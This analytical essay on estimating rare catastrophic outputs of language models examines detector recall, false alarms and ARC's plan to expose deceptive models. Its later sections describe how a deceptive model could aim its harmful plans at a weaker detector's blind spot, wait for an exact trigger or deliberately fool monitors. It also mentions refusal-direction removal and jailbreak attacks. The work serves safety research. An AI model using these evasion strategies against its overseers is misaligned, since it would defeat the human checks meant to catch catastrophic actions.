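Running a model 10,000 times per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by partly removing a direction in its activations associated with refusing. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. For example, if the unsafe version gives an answer with probability one in 100 and the original with probability one in a million, each occurrence counts as a ten-thousandth of a harmful answer.

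If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, the weights are unreliable. To keep the two close, Angell and colleagues could blend the unsafe version's word probabilities with the original's, or let the unsafe version write only the first few words. They chose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with those from sampling the original model 10,000 times. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate some probabilities around one in 10,000.

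The comparison leaves out requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000. Some estimates are much lower, such as the 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Plain sampling could not check that estimate, and it might be much too low if the original model has a way of giving a harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely uses.

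The comparison also can't reveal errors in the detector, because the same detector labels both sets of samples. If it misses half of all harmful answers, both methods will give about half the true probability, so they will still agree. If it misses certain kinds of harm, the error would affect importance sampling twice, since Angell and colleagues also used the detector's labels to choose the unsafe version. Their procedure favours versions that produce the kinds of harm the detector flags, and ignores how often they produce the kinds it misses.

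They applied the same method to two faults that don't involve harmful requests, flattery (sycophancy) and made-up facts. For each fault, they used 20 leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the fictional Pacific Tree Octopus. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the fault and coherence, and an answer counted as showing the fault only if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest when the fault was rare. GPT-OSS-120B received only the question and the answer, so it could recognise an invented fact only if it already knew enough about the subject.

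Small changes in a request's wording often shifted the estimates by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million for the original to 19% for the most dangerous paraphrase. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase the other four requests, all about biosecurity, so the results omit some of the requests closest to large-scale harm.

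Angell and colleagues then used the risks of 30% of these 7,725 paraphrases to reliably predict the worst risk among the rest. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so both groups almost certainly contained versions of the same requests. Predicting the risk of a new kind of request would be harder.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause undetected harm. They leave better judges to future work.

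Jones and colleagues had faced the same problem when forecasting rare behaviour at deployment scale. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones's team avoided repeated sampling by calculating the probability that the model would write one specific harmful text, which the team had composed by hand. This probability is exact and requires no judge. But a model that gives the same dangerous instructions in different words may have a negligible probability of writing the chosen text, so the forecast can be accurate for that text but greatly underestimate the probability of the harm.

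### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a method that needs even fewer samples than importance sampling. They start with two versions of a model, Qwen 3 4B and a variant without its refusal direction, which complies with harmful requests far more often. At each word, they blend the two versions' scores, with α = 0 giving the unsafe variant and α = 1 the original. They measure how often the blended model complies at values of α where compliance is common. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as α increases, at least once the rate is below 50%. They fit a line to this trend and extend it to α = 1 to estimate how often the original model complies.

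One study used GPT-5.4-mini as the detector to test a method for estimating rare failures on 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Among the requests with which Qwen 3 4B never complied in 100 attempts, the test was whether the method could distinguish those with which the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts from those with which it never did. The method did this as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many attempts, and better than importance sampling.

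This test measures whether the method ranks the requests correctly. If every estimate were 100 times too low, the ranking and the score would be the same, so the headline figure of 30 doesn't measure how accurate the probabilities are. Pernice and Aranguri show that the extended line is close to the measured rate for some example requests, but they caution that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

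The detector's errors affect an extrapolated rate less obviously than they affect a direct count. If the detector misses half of the harmful answers at every value of α, the fitted line shifts down and the final estimate is half the true rate. The error can be larger if the detector's recall changes with α. Suppose it catches every harmful answer at α = 0.6 but only half at α = 0.8, perhaps because the safer blend hedges its answers and they look more innocent. The fitted line will then be too steep, and the estimate at α = 1 will be only a quarter of the true rate, even if the true rates follow a straight line exactly.

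False alarms affect the extrapolation less. Pernice and Aranguri fit the line with at most 100 attempts at each α, so the rates they use are mostly 1% or more. A detector that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 barely changes these rates. But in a direct count of the original model's answers, if the true rate were one in a million, false alarms would outnumber real cases by about 100 to 1. The extrapolated rate would then be closer to P(H) than the direct count is. The 100,000-attempt test is very sensitive to false alarms, since one wrongly flagged refusal is enough to put a request in the wrong group. Pernice and Aranguri report no check of GPT-5.4-mini's labels.

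### Learned failure regions

Engineers have used a method called subset simulation for over two decades to estimate how likely a structure is to fail. They define a series of increasingly severe conditions that ends in failure, chosen so that about a tenth of the cases that meet one condition also meet the next. A failure with a probability of one in 100,000 then takes five steps, each with a probability of about one in ten. At 20,000 simulations per step, that is about 100,000 simulations. Plain sampling would need about 10 million to estimate the probability to within about 10%.

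Engineers using subset simulation need a number that measures how close each case is to failure, such as how near the stress in a beam comes to its breaking point. There is no obvious equivalent for how close a conversation is to a jailbreak. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the engineer's formula with a score learned from examples of failures and normal cases. The first test used an image model that recognises handwritten digits. The model failed if a small alteration to the image changed the digit it recognised, which a program can check exactly. For 100 test images, the true failure rate averaged 0.40%. Traditional subset simulation estimated 0.96%, while the error with the learned scores was 400 to 500 times smaller.

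Wang and colleagues studied jailbreaks of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A second model kept rewriting each request over 20 turns to try to get a harmful answer. The detector was Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model built to label unsafe text, and they counted an answer as a jailbreak when Llama Guard gave it more than an 80% probability of being unsafe. They computed their learned scores from Llama Guard's internal activations to keep the scores consistent with its labels, so the scores are likely to miss harmful answers that Llama Guard misses.

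The attacker succeeded 5% to 25% of the time in the experiment, so these jailbreaks were not rare. To get a low rate, Wang and colleagues assumed that only a small fraction of users are attackers and multiplied the success rate by that fraction. If one user in 1,000 attacks and a tenth of attacks succeed, the jailbreak rate is one in 10,000.

This calculation assumes that answers to ordinary users contribute almost nothing. That is a strong assumption about what Llama Guard flags, even if it holds for real jailbreaks. If Llama Guard wrongly flagged one ordinary answer in 1,000, there would be about ten false alarms for every real jailbreak, and P(F) would be about eleven times the experiment's reference rate.

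Wang and colleagues are explicit that their learned region only approximates the jailbreaks that Llama Guard flags. They estimate the probability that an answer falls in the region, A, and convert it into the probability of a jailbreak, T:

P(T) = P(A) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of answers in the region that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that fall in the region. For example, if the region has a probability of 3 in 10,000, with 80% precision and 60% recall, the jailbreak probability is 4 in 10,000. Wang and colleagues measure both against Llama Guard's labels, so the conversion corrects for differences between the learned region and Llama Guard. Correcting for Llama Guard's mistakes would need reliable labels from another source.

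With the best learned score, the estimates were within 2.6% of the reference rates on average. The reference rates had a margin of error of about 28%, so the estimates could be further than that from the true rates. When Wang and colleagues applied the same precision and recall to jailbreaks made by a different kind of attack, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.93% after they remeasured precision and recall on labelled examples of the new attack. This is some of the clearest evidence in these experiments that error rates measured on one kind of output may not apply to another. Developers can't remeasure them for a kind of catastrophe if they have no examples of it.

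*SCARCE* also provides a statistical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the probability being estimated. The estimate could still be far too low, which would be the more dangerous mistake.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) defines failure by a separate, fixed rule and uses a learned score only to help find failures. The score therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but the rule must still be correct about whether a failure occurred. The paper explains that a learned score would make a poor definition of failure. To define the event exactly, it would have to separate failures from non-failures across the whole relevant range of possible texts, and ordinary runs supply very few failures to learn from. A detector trained on examples of catastrophes faces the same difficulty.

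The table lists what each group used as a detector and what its experiments leave untested.

| Study | Event | Detector | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Model outputs a chosen token | Exact comparison of tokens | Any detector that can make mistakes |
| *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* | Same as Wu and Hilton | Exact comparison of tokens | Any detector that can make mistakes |
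| Jones and colleagues | Model writes a chosen harmful text | Probability of that exact text | Whether the text represents other harmful answers |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful, flattering or made-up answer | Fine-tuned Gemma-2B; GPT-OSS-120B | False alarms on refusals; harm that the judges miss |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Compliance with a harmful request | GPT-5.4-mini | Whether recall is the same for the blended models and the original |
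| Wang and colleagues | Jailbreak | Llama-Guard-3-8B, approximated by a learned region | Llama Guard's own misses, and its false alarms on ordinary answers |

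## How missed catastrophes and false alarms distort the estimate

Angell and colleagues, Pernice and Aranguri, and Wang and colleagues all counted a judge's labels without correcting for the judge's mistakes. Researchers can correct for these mistakes if they know the detector's recall, r, which is the share of truly catastrophic outputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, which is the share of harmless outputs it flags.

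### The correction formula

Write h for the true catastrophe probability, P(H). Catastrophic outputs make up a share h of everything M produces, and the detector flags a share r of them, which adds r·h to the flagged probability. Harmless outputs make up the remaining 1 − h, and the detector flags a share f of them, which adds f·(1 − h). Together:

P(F) = r·h + f·(1 − h)

Solving for h gives:

h = (P(F) − f) / (r − f)

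If a detector with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 3% of outputs, the true rate of catastrophic outputs is (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5%.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, because some healthy people test positive and some sick people test negative.

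*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models that grade other models' answers. It estimates r and f from a calibration set of answers labelled by both people and the judge. It also shows that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below f/(f + 1 − r), and too low when the true rate is above that. For a detector with 90% recall that flags one harmless output in 10,000, the crossover is at about one in 1,000. The uncorrected rate therefore overstates the frequency of any catastrophe rarer than that, even though the detector misses a tenth of them.

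The formula requires r to be larger than f, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the two are close. If r is 12% and f is 10%, an error of one percentage point in P(F) moves the estimate of h by 50 percentage points.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether reviewers of a scientific paper had raised similar points. The researchers compared its answers with known labels for 164 pairs. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, so r was 87.1% and f was 3.2%. They then corrected its results on 65,704 pairs, assuming that both rates stayed the same. When GPT-5.4 matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the formula gave a negative number, which they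 replaced with zero. That is reasonable for a study of peer review, but a detector with the same false-alarm rate would be useless for finding events that occur once in a million outputs.

### What a blind spot does to a low estimate

Missed catastrophes limit how low researchers can show the true risk to be, but not how low the estimate can go. A detector that flags nothing gives P(F) = 0 for every model, however dangerous.

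Suppose the detector never flags a certain kind of catastrophic output, and M produces that kind with probability b. P(H) is then at least b, even if P(F) is zero. Claiming that P(H) is below one in a billion therefore requires a reason to believe that b is also below one in a billion, and an estimate of P(F) cannot provide that reason.

Partial recall is much less damaging. The detector's flags include the catastrophes it catches, r·h, and any false alarms, so h cannot exceed P(F)/r, whatever the false-alarm rate. Compared with perfect recall, missing half of all catastrophes doubles this upper bound, and missing 99% raises it a hundredfold. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies on the difference between partial and zero recall. If the weaker system that checks M's suggestions has a low chance of recognising a catastrophic action, ARC expects poor estimates that can still separate deceptive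 models from benign ones. If it has no chance and M knows this, a deceptive model could cause a catastrophe while appearing benign.

Recall r depends on M as well as on the detector, so the recall measured on a test set can be wrong for M. Suppose a detector catches every plan for a toxic release but no plan that slowly weakens a dam. On a test set with nine toxic-release plans for each dam plan, its recall is 90%. If M's catastrophic plans all concern dams, its recall on M is zero. Researchers who divided their estimate of zero by 0.9 to correct for missed catastrophes would still get zero.

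### False alarms put a floor under P(F)

Even if M never causes a catastrophe, the detector will flag some of its outputs, so P(F) cannot fall much below the false-alarm rate f. A true risk much smaller than f therefore has little effect on P(F).

Suppose M gives a catastrophic output once in a million inputs, and the detector has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. P(F) is then about 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ = 1.009 × 10⁻⁴. For a model that never causes a catastrophe, it would be 1.000 × 10⁻⁴. These values differ by less than 1%, and no method so far comes near the accuracy needed to tell them apart. On the largest model that Wu and Hilton tested, their best method's average loss was about the same as if every estimate were four times too low.

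Even if the researchers knew P(F) exactly, they would still have to know f to within a fraction of a percent before subtracting it. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues give, reducing the standard error of h to half of h would take about 500 million harmless outputs with reliable labels. While collecting them, the labellers would find about 500 catastrophes, so they could estimate h directly without the detector.

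When researchers sample outputs, they can reduce this problem by checking the flagged ones by hand. In this example, about one flag in 112 marks a real catastrophe, so a reviewer who reads the hundred or so flags from a million outputs will find about one. A mechanistic estimate gives a probability without producing any outputs, so a reviewer has nothing to check.

ARC notes that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make an image classifier give almost any label, and that some harmless engineering plans might similarly fool a detector. If benign models produce such plans more often than deceptive models slip up during training, the estimate cannot be used to tell benign models from deceptive ones. ARC's idea of flagging whatever the detector cannot interpret should raise recall, but it also raises the false-alarm rate, f.

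### A one-in-a-million chance of detection

Suppose M gives a catastrophic output once in 1,000 inputs, and the detector catches only one catastrophe in a million and never raises a false alarm. Then P(F) is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶, or one in a billion. This underestimates the true rate by a factor of a million, but it is not zero. Sampling would need about a billion runs to produce one flag, but a mechanistic estimator might still distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero.

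This explains a surprising reply ARC made in the comments on its 2024 essay. A reader argued that developers who train a model against such an estimate need a robust detector as well as a robust estimator. ARC agreed that the detector would have to be reasonably robust, but thought that, for example, at least a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be fine. That is enough for ARC's main purpose of telling deceptive models from benign ones.

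The remark holds only if the rate of caught catastrophes, r·h, stands out from the false-alarm rate, f, so in this example f has to be well below one in a billion. If f were one in 100 million, P(F) would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ for the dangerous model and 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ for a harmless one. If the estimator can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, P(F) has to be more than 100 times f, so f can be at most about one in 100 billion. ARC's argument that a benign model does not hit on a catastrophe by accident does not limit f, because a false alarm only requires the detector to make a mistake. However, f need not be this low for every model, because ARC asks only that developers can find some useful M that almost never triggers the detector. Developers might train M to avoid harmless plans that look suspicious, though this could also change recall.

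The minimum recall has to hold for every kind of catastrophe, because an average recall of one in a million could consist of a few kinds that the detector always catches and many that it never catches. If recall is at least one in a million for every kind, P(H) is at most a million times P(F). Using this bound to show that P(H) is below one in a billion would require showing that P(F) is below 10⁻¹⁵. Wu and Hilton's benchmark stopped at probabilities of one in a billion.

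A detector can have a one-in-a-million chance of flagging a plan only if something varies between runs. The variation can come from random choices inside the detector, such as which experiments it runs, or from small differences in how M writes the same plan. Without either, the detector always flags the plan or never does, so it might always miss a catastrophe that a slightly different detector would catch.

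ARC is even more optimistic in its example of a diamond in a guarded vault. It suggests that a skilled robber who tampers with the sensors might still get caught one time in a trillion, so minimising detectable tampering could protect the diamond. At that recall, a robber who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts adds 10⁻¹⁵ to P(F), so false alarms would have to be rarer than that.

### Why recall is hard to measure

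Testers can measure recall by giving the detector catastrophic outputs and counting how many it flags. If it flags all 300 in a test set, the rule of three (3/n) gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the miss rate. A miss rate of 1% would barely change the corrected estimate, because the correction formula would divide P(F) by 0.99 rather than 1.

The 1% that the detector might miss could all be one kind of catastrophe. A kind that makes up 1% of what the testers would think of has about a 5% chance of being absent from all 300 tests, but it might make up most of the catastrophes M would actually cause. The bound also assumes that the 300 cases are independent draws. If the testers wrote 30 versions each of ten ideas, the test is closer to ten independent cases than to 300.

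People or weaker models must write the test cases for a catastrophe detector, because nobody has a collection of real catastrophic plans from AI systems. They can only write plans that they know to be catastrophic, and a detector built by similar people is most likely to recognise these. But the detector is supposed to catch plans from a more capable model, some of which the testers might not be able to understand.

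The test set can contain a much larger share of catastrophes than M's real outputs do, because the formula uses r and f separately. Lee and colleagues show that, unlike some rival methods, the formula remains unbiased under a shift between the calibration and test data. But r and f must be the same on M's real outputs as on the test set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls the corresponding assumption, that a judge has the same error rates for every model it judges, "judge-invariance". Under this assumption, researchers can measure those rates once and reuse them.

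Testing the weaker claim, that recall is at least one in a million, brings back the original difficulty of estimating a very small probability. If the detector misses a catastrophic plan a thousand times, testers cannot tell whether its chance of catching the plan is one in a million or zero. They would need millions of runs per plan or a low probability estimator for the detector itself. This is still easier than estimating how often M would produce the plan, because testers already have the plan.

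### How often judges miss harmful outputs

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured how often four open-source judges missed harmful answers and how often they flagged harmless ones. They used 100 answers to harmful requests, half of which a majority of three people had labeled harmful. They then had another model retell the answers as stories, and new human labels for the stories matched the original labels in every case.

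| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmful answers missed after retelling | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% |

The retelling tripled HarmBench's misses without changing the instructions in the answers. It hardly affected Llama Guard 3, the judge that Wang and colleagues used for jailbreaks. Each rate comes from only 50 answers, so WildGuard's 2% miss rate is a single miss, and its true rate could be about 10%. The false-alarm rates are for answers to harmful requests, and ordinary requests would presumably set off far fewer false alarms.

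Judges do much worse on harder test material. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that four models gave to harmful requests under several kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four judges did on average only slightly better than a coin flip. The HarmBench judge was right about 45% of the time for one model's answers to direct requests and 58% for another's. On a balanced set, an accuracy of 50% means that r equals f, so the correction formula would not work for the first model. The difference in the judge's accuracy between the two models is direct evidence against judge-invariance.

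However, the study probably makes judges look worse than they usually are. To save effort, the researchers first ran another judge, from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and had people label only the answers it flagged. The harmless answers were therefore all ones that this judge had wrongly flagged. Nobody counted the harmful answers it missed, so the study can correct reported attack success rates for false alarms but not for these misses.

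Judges differ in which mistake they make more often. *UDHRBench* (2026) tests whether they recognise human-rights violations in models' answers. Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-focused model Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, with every prompt tested. Fanar made up to about 20 misses for each false alarm, though adding examples to the prompt reduced this to about five. One judge often refused to assess the violating answers because of its built-in safety filter. A developer who counted these refusals as "not flagged" would miss those violations.

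How well a judge detects harm also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The paper compares judges for consistency without reference labels, so it cannot give miss rates. But a dangerous engineering plan presumably resembles bad financial advice more than violent text, so judges may be more likely to miss it.

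Some of the lowest recall comes from a system unrelated to catastrophes. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's ordering assistant for a coffee brand, in which a judge scored each conversation and an automatic gate decided whether it passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects and the gate flagged none. In another batch, it caught two of nine recurring problems. The judge was better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than faults that required comparing several turns, such as an order that went through without a clear confirmation.

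The judge had often detected these faults too. In a set of 220 conversations, its notes described a suspected bug in 125, but its scoring sheet had no category for most of these bugs. The gate also ignored the scores and failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Recall therefore depends on every step between the output and the final label, and a detector can miss every fault that its judge identifies.

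Zhang and colleagues applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to the results. If a gate with a recall of about 20% flagged a tenth of conversations and had no false alarms, about half of the conversations would contain a defect. The formula could not correct the result for the batch with no flags, because scaling zero still gives zero. They treat the estimate of half as a rough illustration, since they measured recall per type of defect rather than per conversation and their test conversations were unusually hard. The human labels were also incomplete. When two people independently reviewed the same 80 conversations, one found 15 with defects and the other found nine. If people miss some of the same harms that a judge misses, recall measured against their labels will be too high.

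### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Even if researchers measured r and f carefully, they might be wrong about something else. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this matters most when a calculated probability is very small. A safety study that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion really gives the chance on the condition that its own argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. Then:

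P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it does. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance of disaster from a flawed argument. The overall probability is therefore just over one in a million, a thousand times the study's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

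One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on correct doses. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

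Their main case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. An influential analysis put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far higher than the calculated risk. The collider had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a real gap in the analysis. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, which people would observe whatever the risk, because nobody would be left to observe a destroyed Earth. Their corrected figure was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a larger danger.

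*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same argument to courts hearing legal challenges against such experiments. It notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is also the number in ARC's example with 20 independent features. No argument that people have written is reliable enough to justify such a low probability of real harm.

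For the engineering assistant, the argument A is the chain that leads from an estimate of P(F) to a claim about P(H). It requires that the estimator's code is right, its independence assumptions hold, D resembles real use, and the detector has no blind spot that M's outputs fall into. The last condition is especially hard to check. Suppose the estimate is one in a trillion, but there is a 1% chance that the detector has such a blind spot and a 10% chance that M has harmful aims. Suppose also that if both are true, M acts on those aims within the blind spot once in 1,000 inputs. If the two chances are independent, the blind spot adds 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the probability of a catastrophe on a given input. Lowering the estimate from one in a trillion to one in a quadrillion would then change the total probability by less than one part in a million.

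The one in a million is a best guess that averages over what the researchers do not know about M and the detector. The real rate is either about one in 1,000 or close to zero, so no one would observe a rate of one in a million. My numbers are invented, and a developer with good evidence that M has no harmful aims could use a much smaller probability that it does. But that evidence could not come from P(F), because a model that acts only within the blind spot leaves P(F) unchanged.

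Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated risk is extremely low, a possible flaw in the calculation should raise the estimate, because practically any alternative is higher. This is their reply to the objection that a possible flaw only adds uncertainty and the true risk could just as well be lower. When the calculated probability is close to one, practically any alternative is lower. A high P(F) from a detector with a very low false-alarm rate is good evidence that something is wrong with M, since a blind spot cannot produce flags, but a tiny P(F) is much weaker evidence that M is safe.

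Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because any argument that an action is safe might be flawed. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster. This answer does not cover a powerful AI model, because people can describe plausible ways for it to cause disaster. Ord and colleagues also accept that their own paper may be wrong, but they calculate that even if there is a 90% chance that it is, a reader should raise the study's estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

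Their remedy is to add independent arguments. The safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider has three, so if the black holes do not evaporate as expected, the other two still limit the danger. They also recommend testing a method's predictions on smaller and more common disasters. An AI developer could do this by checking the detector on milder harms that people can recognise. This would find gross errors, but a detector that caught every faulty bridge design could still miss a design for a doomsday device.

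Developers could use several separately built detectors and count an output as catastrophic if any of them flags it. The gain depends on whether the detectors have different blind spots, and current judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on answers that every other judge had misjudged. If two detectors each had an independent 1% chance of a serious blind spot, the chance that both had one would be one in 10,000. If the second detector shared half of the first's possible blind spots, the chance would be one in 200.

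## When the model knows what the detector misses

A blind spot in the detector matters only if M's harmful outputs fall into it. A deceptive model could ensure this by working out which harmful plans the detector would miss and suggesting only those. Whether it can do this depends on how the detector works and how much more capable M is than the detector.

### A weaker judge with four advantages

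The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would build the engineering assistant's detector from a weaker AI system that the developers trust not to have harmful aims, though it can still make mistakes. To make up for M's greater ability, ARC would give the weaker system more time, let it question M and run its own experiments, and have it flag anything it doesn't understand.

Each advantage has a limit. Extra time does little to reveal a danger that depends on chemistry the weaker model has never learned. M answers the questions, so a false but consistent account will pass. The experiments cover only the claims the weaker model thinks to test. The rule of caution applies only when the weaker model notices that it doesn't understand something. If M describes a dangerous vent as an ordinary pressure valve and the description makes sense, the weaker model has no reason to flag the vent.

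ARC describes two ways the design could fail. In one, the weaker model has no chance of catching certain catastrophic plans, and M knows which ones.

M can evade the detector much more often if it knows where the detector's blind spot is. Suppose a tenth of the catastrophic plans available to M lie in the blind spot. If M doesn't know this, about nine in ten of its harmful plans will fall outside the blind spot, where the detector might catch them. If M knows where the blind spot is, it can choose a plan from it every time. M might not need to see the detector to locate the blind spot. For example, if the detector is a model trained two years earlier, M could infer that it has no information about a compound discovered since.

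The other failure is that harmless models set off false alarms more often than deceptive models reveal their deception. The rule of caution could make this worse as M improves. A much more capable M would presumably suggest many harmless designs that the weaker model can't follow and would therefore flag. If the developers relaxed the rule to allow these designs, they would also allow catastrophic plans that the weaker model can't follow.

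### The argument from a deceptive model's mistakes

ARC argues that estimation can expose a deceptive model even if the detector is imperfect. The argument has four premises:

1. A deceptive model sometimes wrongly judges that it is safe to act on its aims.
2. The detector can catch some of the resulting actions.
3. A harmless model almost never triggers the detector, even by accident.
4. An estimator can resolve the difference between the two models' flagged probabilities.

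The last premise requires the rate of caught slips to stand out from the false-alarm rate, f.

The table uses invented figures for a model that slips once in a million inputs, and leaves out false alarms.

| Situation | P(H) | Recall on M's slips | Contribution to P(F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector catches every catastrophe | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| The detector misses 999 in 1,000 at random | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |
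| M aims for the blind spot but misjudges it once in 1,000 attempts, and the detector catches everything outside it | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |
| M aims for the blind spot and never misjudges it | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |

Random misses make the signal a thousand times weaker, but a good enough estimator could still distinguish it from zero. If M never misjudges the blind spot, M is just as dangerous as in the other rows, but its flagged probability is the same as a harmless model's.

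ARC's argument relies on M's mistakes about whether it is in a test. If M acts only within the detector's blind spot, those mistakes alone don't expose it, because the detector will also miss its plans in a test. M would also have to be wrong about what the detector misses. As M becomes more capable, it will presumably make this second error less often, so the signal could fade as M becomes more dangerous.

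### Models that wait for an exact signal

A model that infers the date from news articles, as in Hilton's 2032 example, must weigh many uncertain clues and will probably sometimes be wrong. A model with an exact trigger may never be wrong. Matolcsi describes an AI that waits for the prime factors of RSA-2048, an example credited to ARC's founder, Paul Christiano. The AI can check the factors by multiplying them, so testers can't trick it with false ones. Each factor has 309 digits, and a tester who guessed at random would have about one chance in 10³⁰⁸ of finding one. Matolcsi concludes that even a perfect estimator would give an astronomically low probability of catastrophe on any distribution testers could construct.

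ARC has suggested two ways to deal with such triggers. The first, in *Competing with sampling*, is to let D include distributions that nobody can sample from. For example, "the prime factors of RSA-2048" describes an input precisely, although nobody can write it down. An estimator that needs no samples might still predict what M would do on that input. This would help only with triggers that the testers had thought of.

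ARC hopes more broadly to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system", so that if M expects a certain input, the estimate reflects that expectation. Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, writes that he still can't explain what it means to know as much as the model or its training process does. One reading is that researchers should extract the probability M assigns to the trigger. He objects that this is no different from extracting any other belief M wants to hide, and that passing distributions through the network wouldn't help.

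A model that waits for an exact signal gives up every earlier opportunity to act, though, and its developers may replace it before anyone factors the number. A model trying to act within a year or two would have to rely on ordinary clues, and ARC's first premise is most plausible for such a model.

### Fooling the detector on purpose

ARC aims to build a detector so robust that M can fool it only by deliberately thinking about how to do so. This would largely eliminate accidental misses, so the detector would probably catch a deceptive model that slipped without considering it. But M could still fool the detector deliberately, and the argument fails in that case.

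The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to use M's internal computation to tell whether a plan looked harmless because it was harmless or because M had designed it to look that way. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes this work as "mostly on the back burner", and its author cannot yet explain how the method would work. Until the method exists, the argument depends on M either not knowing the detector's blind spot or making mistakes about it.

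### Harmless models and other models

ARC compares a deceptive model with a benign counterpart, but developers have only M. If they estimate a one-in-a-billion probability that the detector flags M's output, they need to know whether the probability for an equally capable harmless model would be one in a trillion or also one in a billion. That depends on how often the detector flags harmless plans, which may be too advanced for the developers to judge.

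Some models are also dangerous without being deceptive. Matolcsi mentions models that some prompts make "angry", as happened with Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot. Such a model could do serious harm if it ran critical infrastructure, even without a hidden plan. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes current AI systems as obsessively focused on their short-term goals, and expects them to take over only if this helped with the immediate task. An engineering assistant like this might suggest a catastrophic shortcut because it solved the problem. A high flagged probability would be a correct warning about either model, but it would not show that the model was deceptive.

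### Whether an estimator could see the signal

Even if the detector catches some of a deceptive model's slips, the estimator still has to find the signal in M's weights. ARC explains why it thinks this is possible with an example from logic. Suppose M acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies every clause of a formula. Each clause involves three yes-or-no variables, and seven of their eight possible settings satisfy it. If the formula has 100 independent clauses, a random input satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million.

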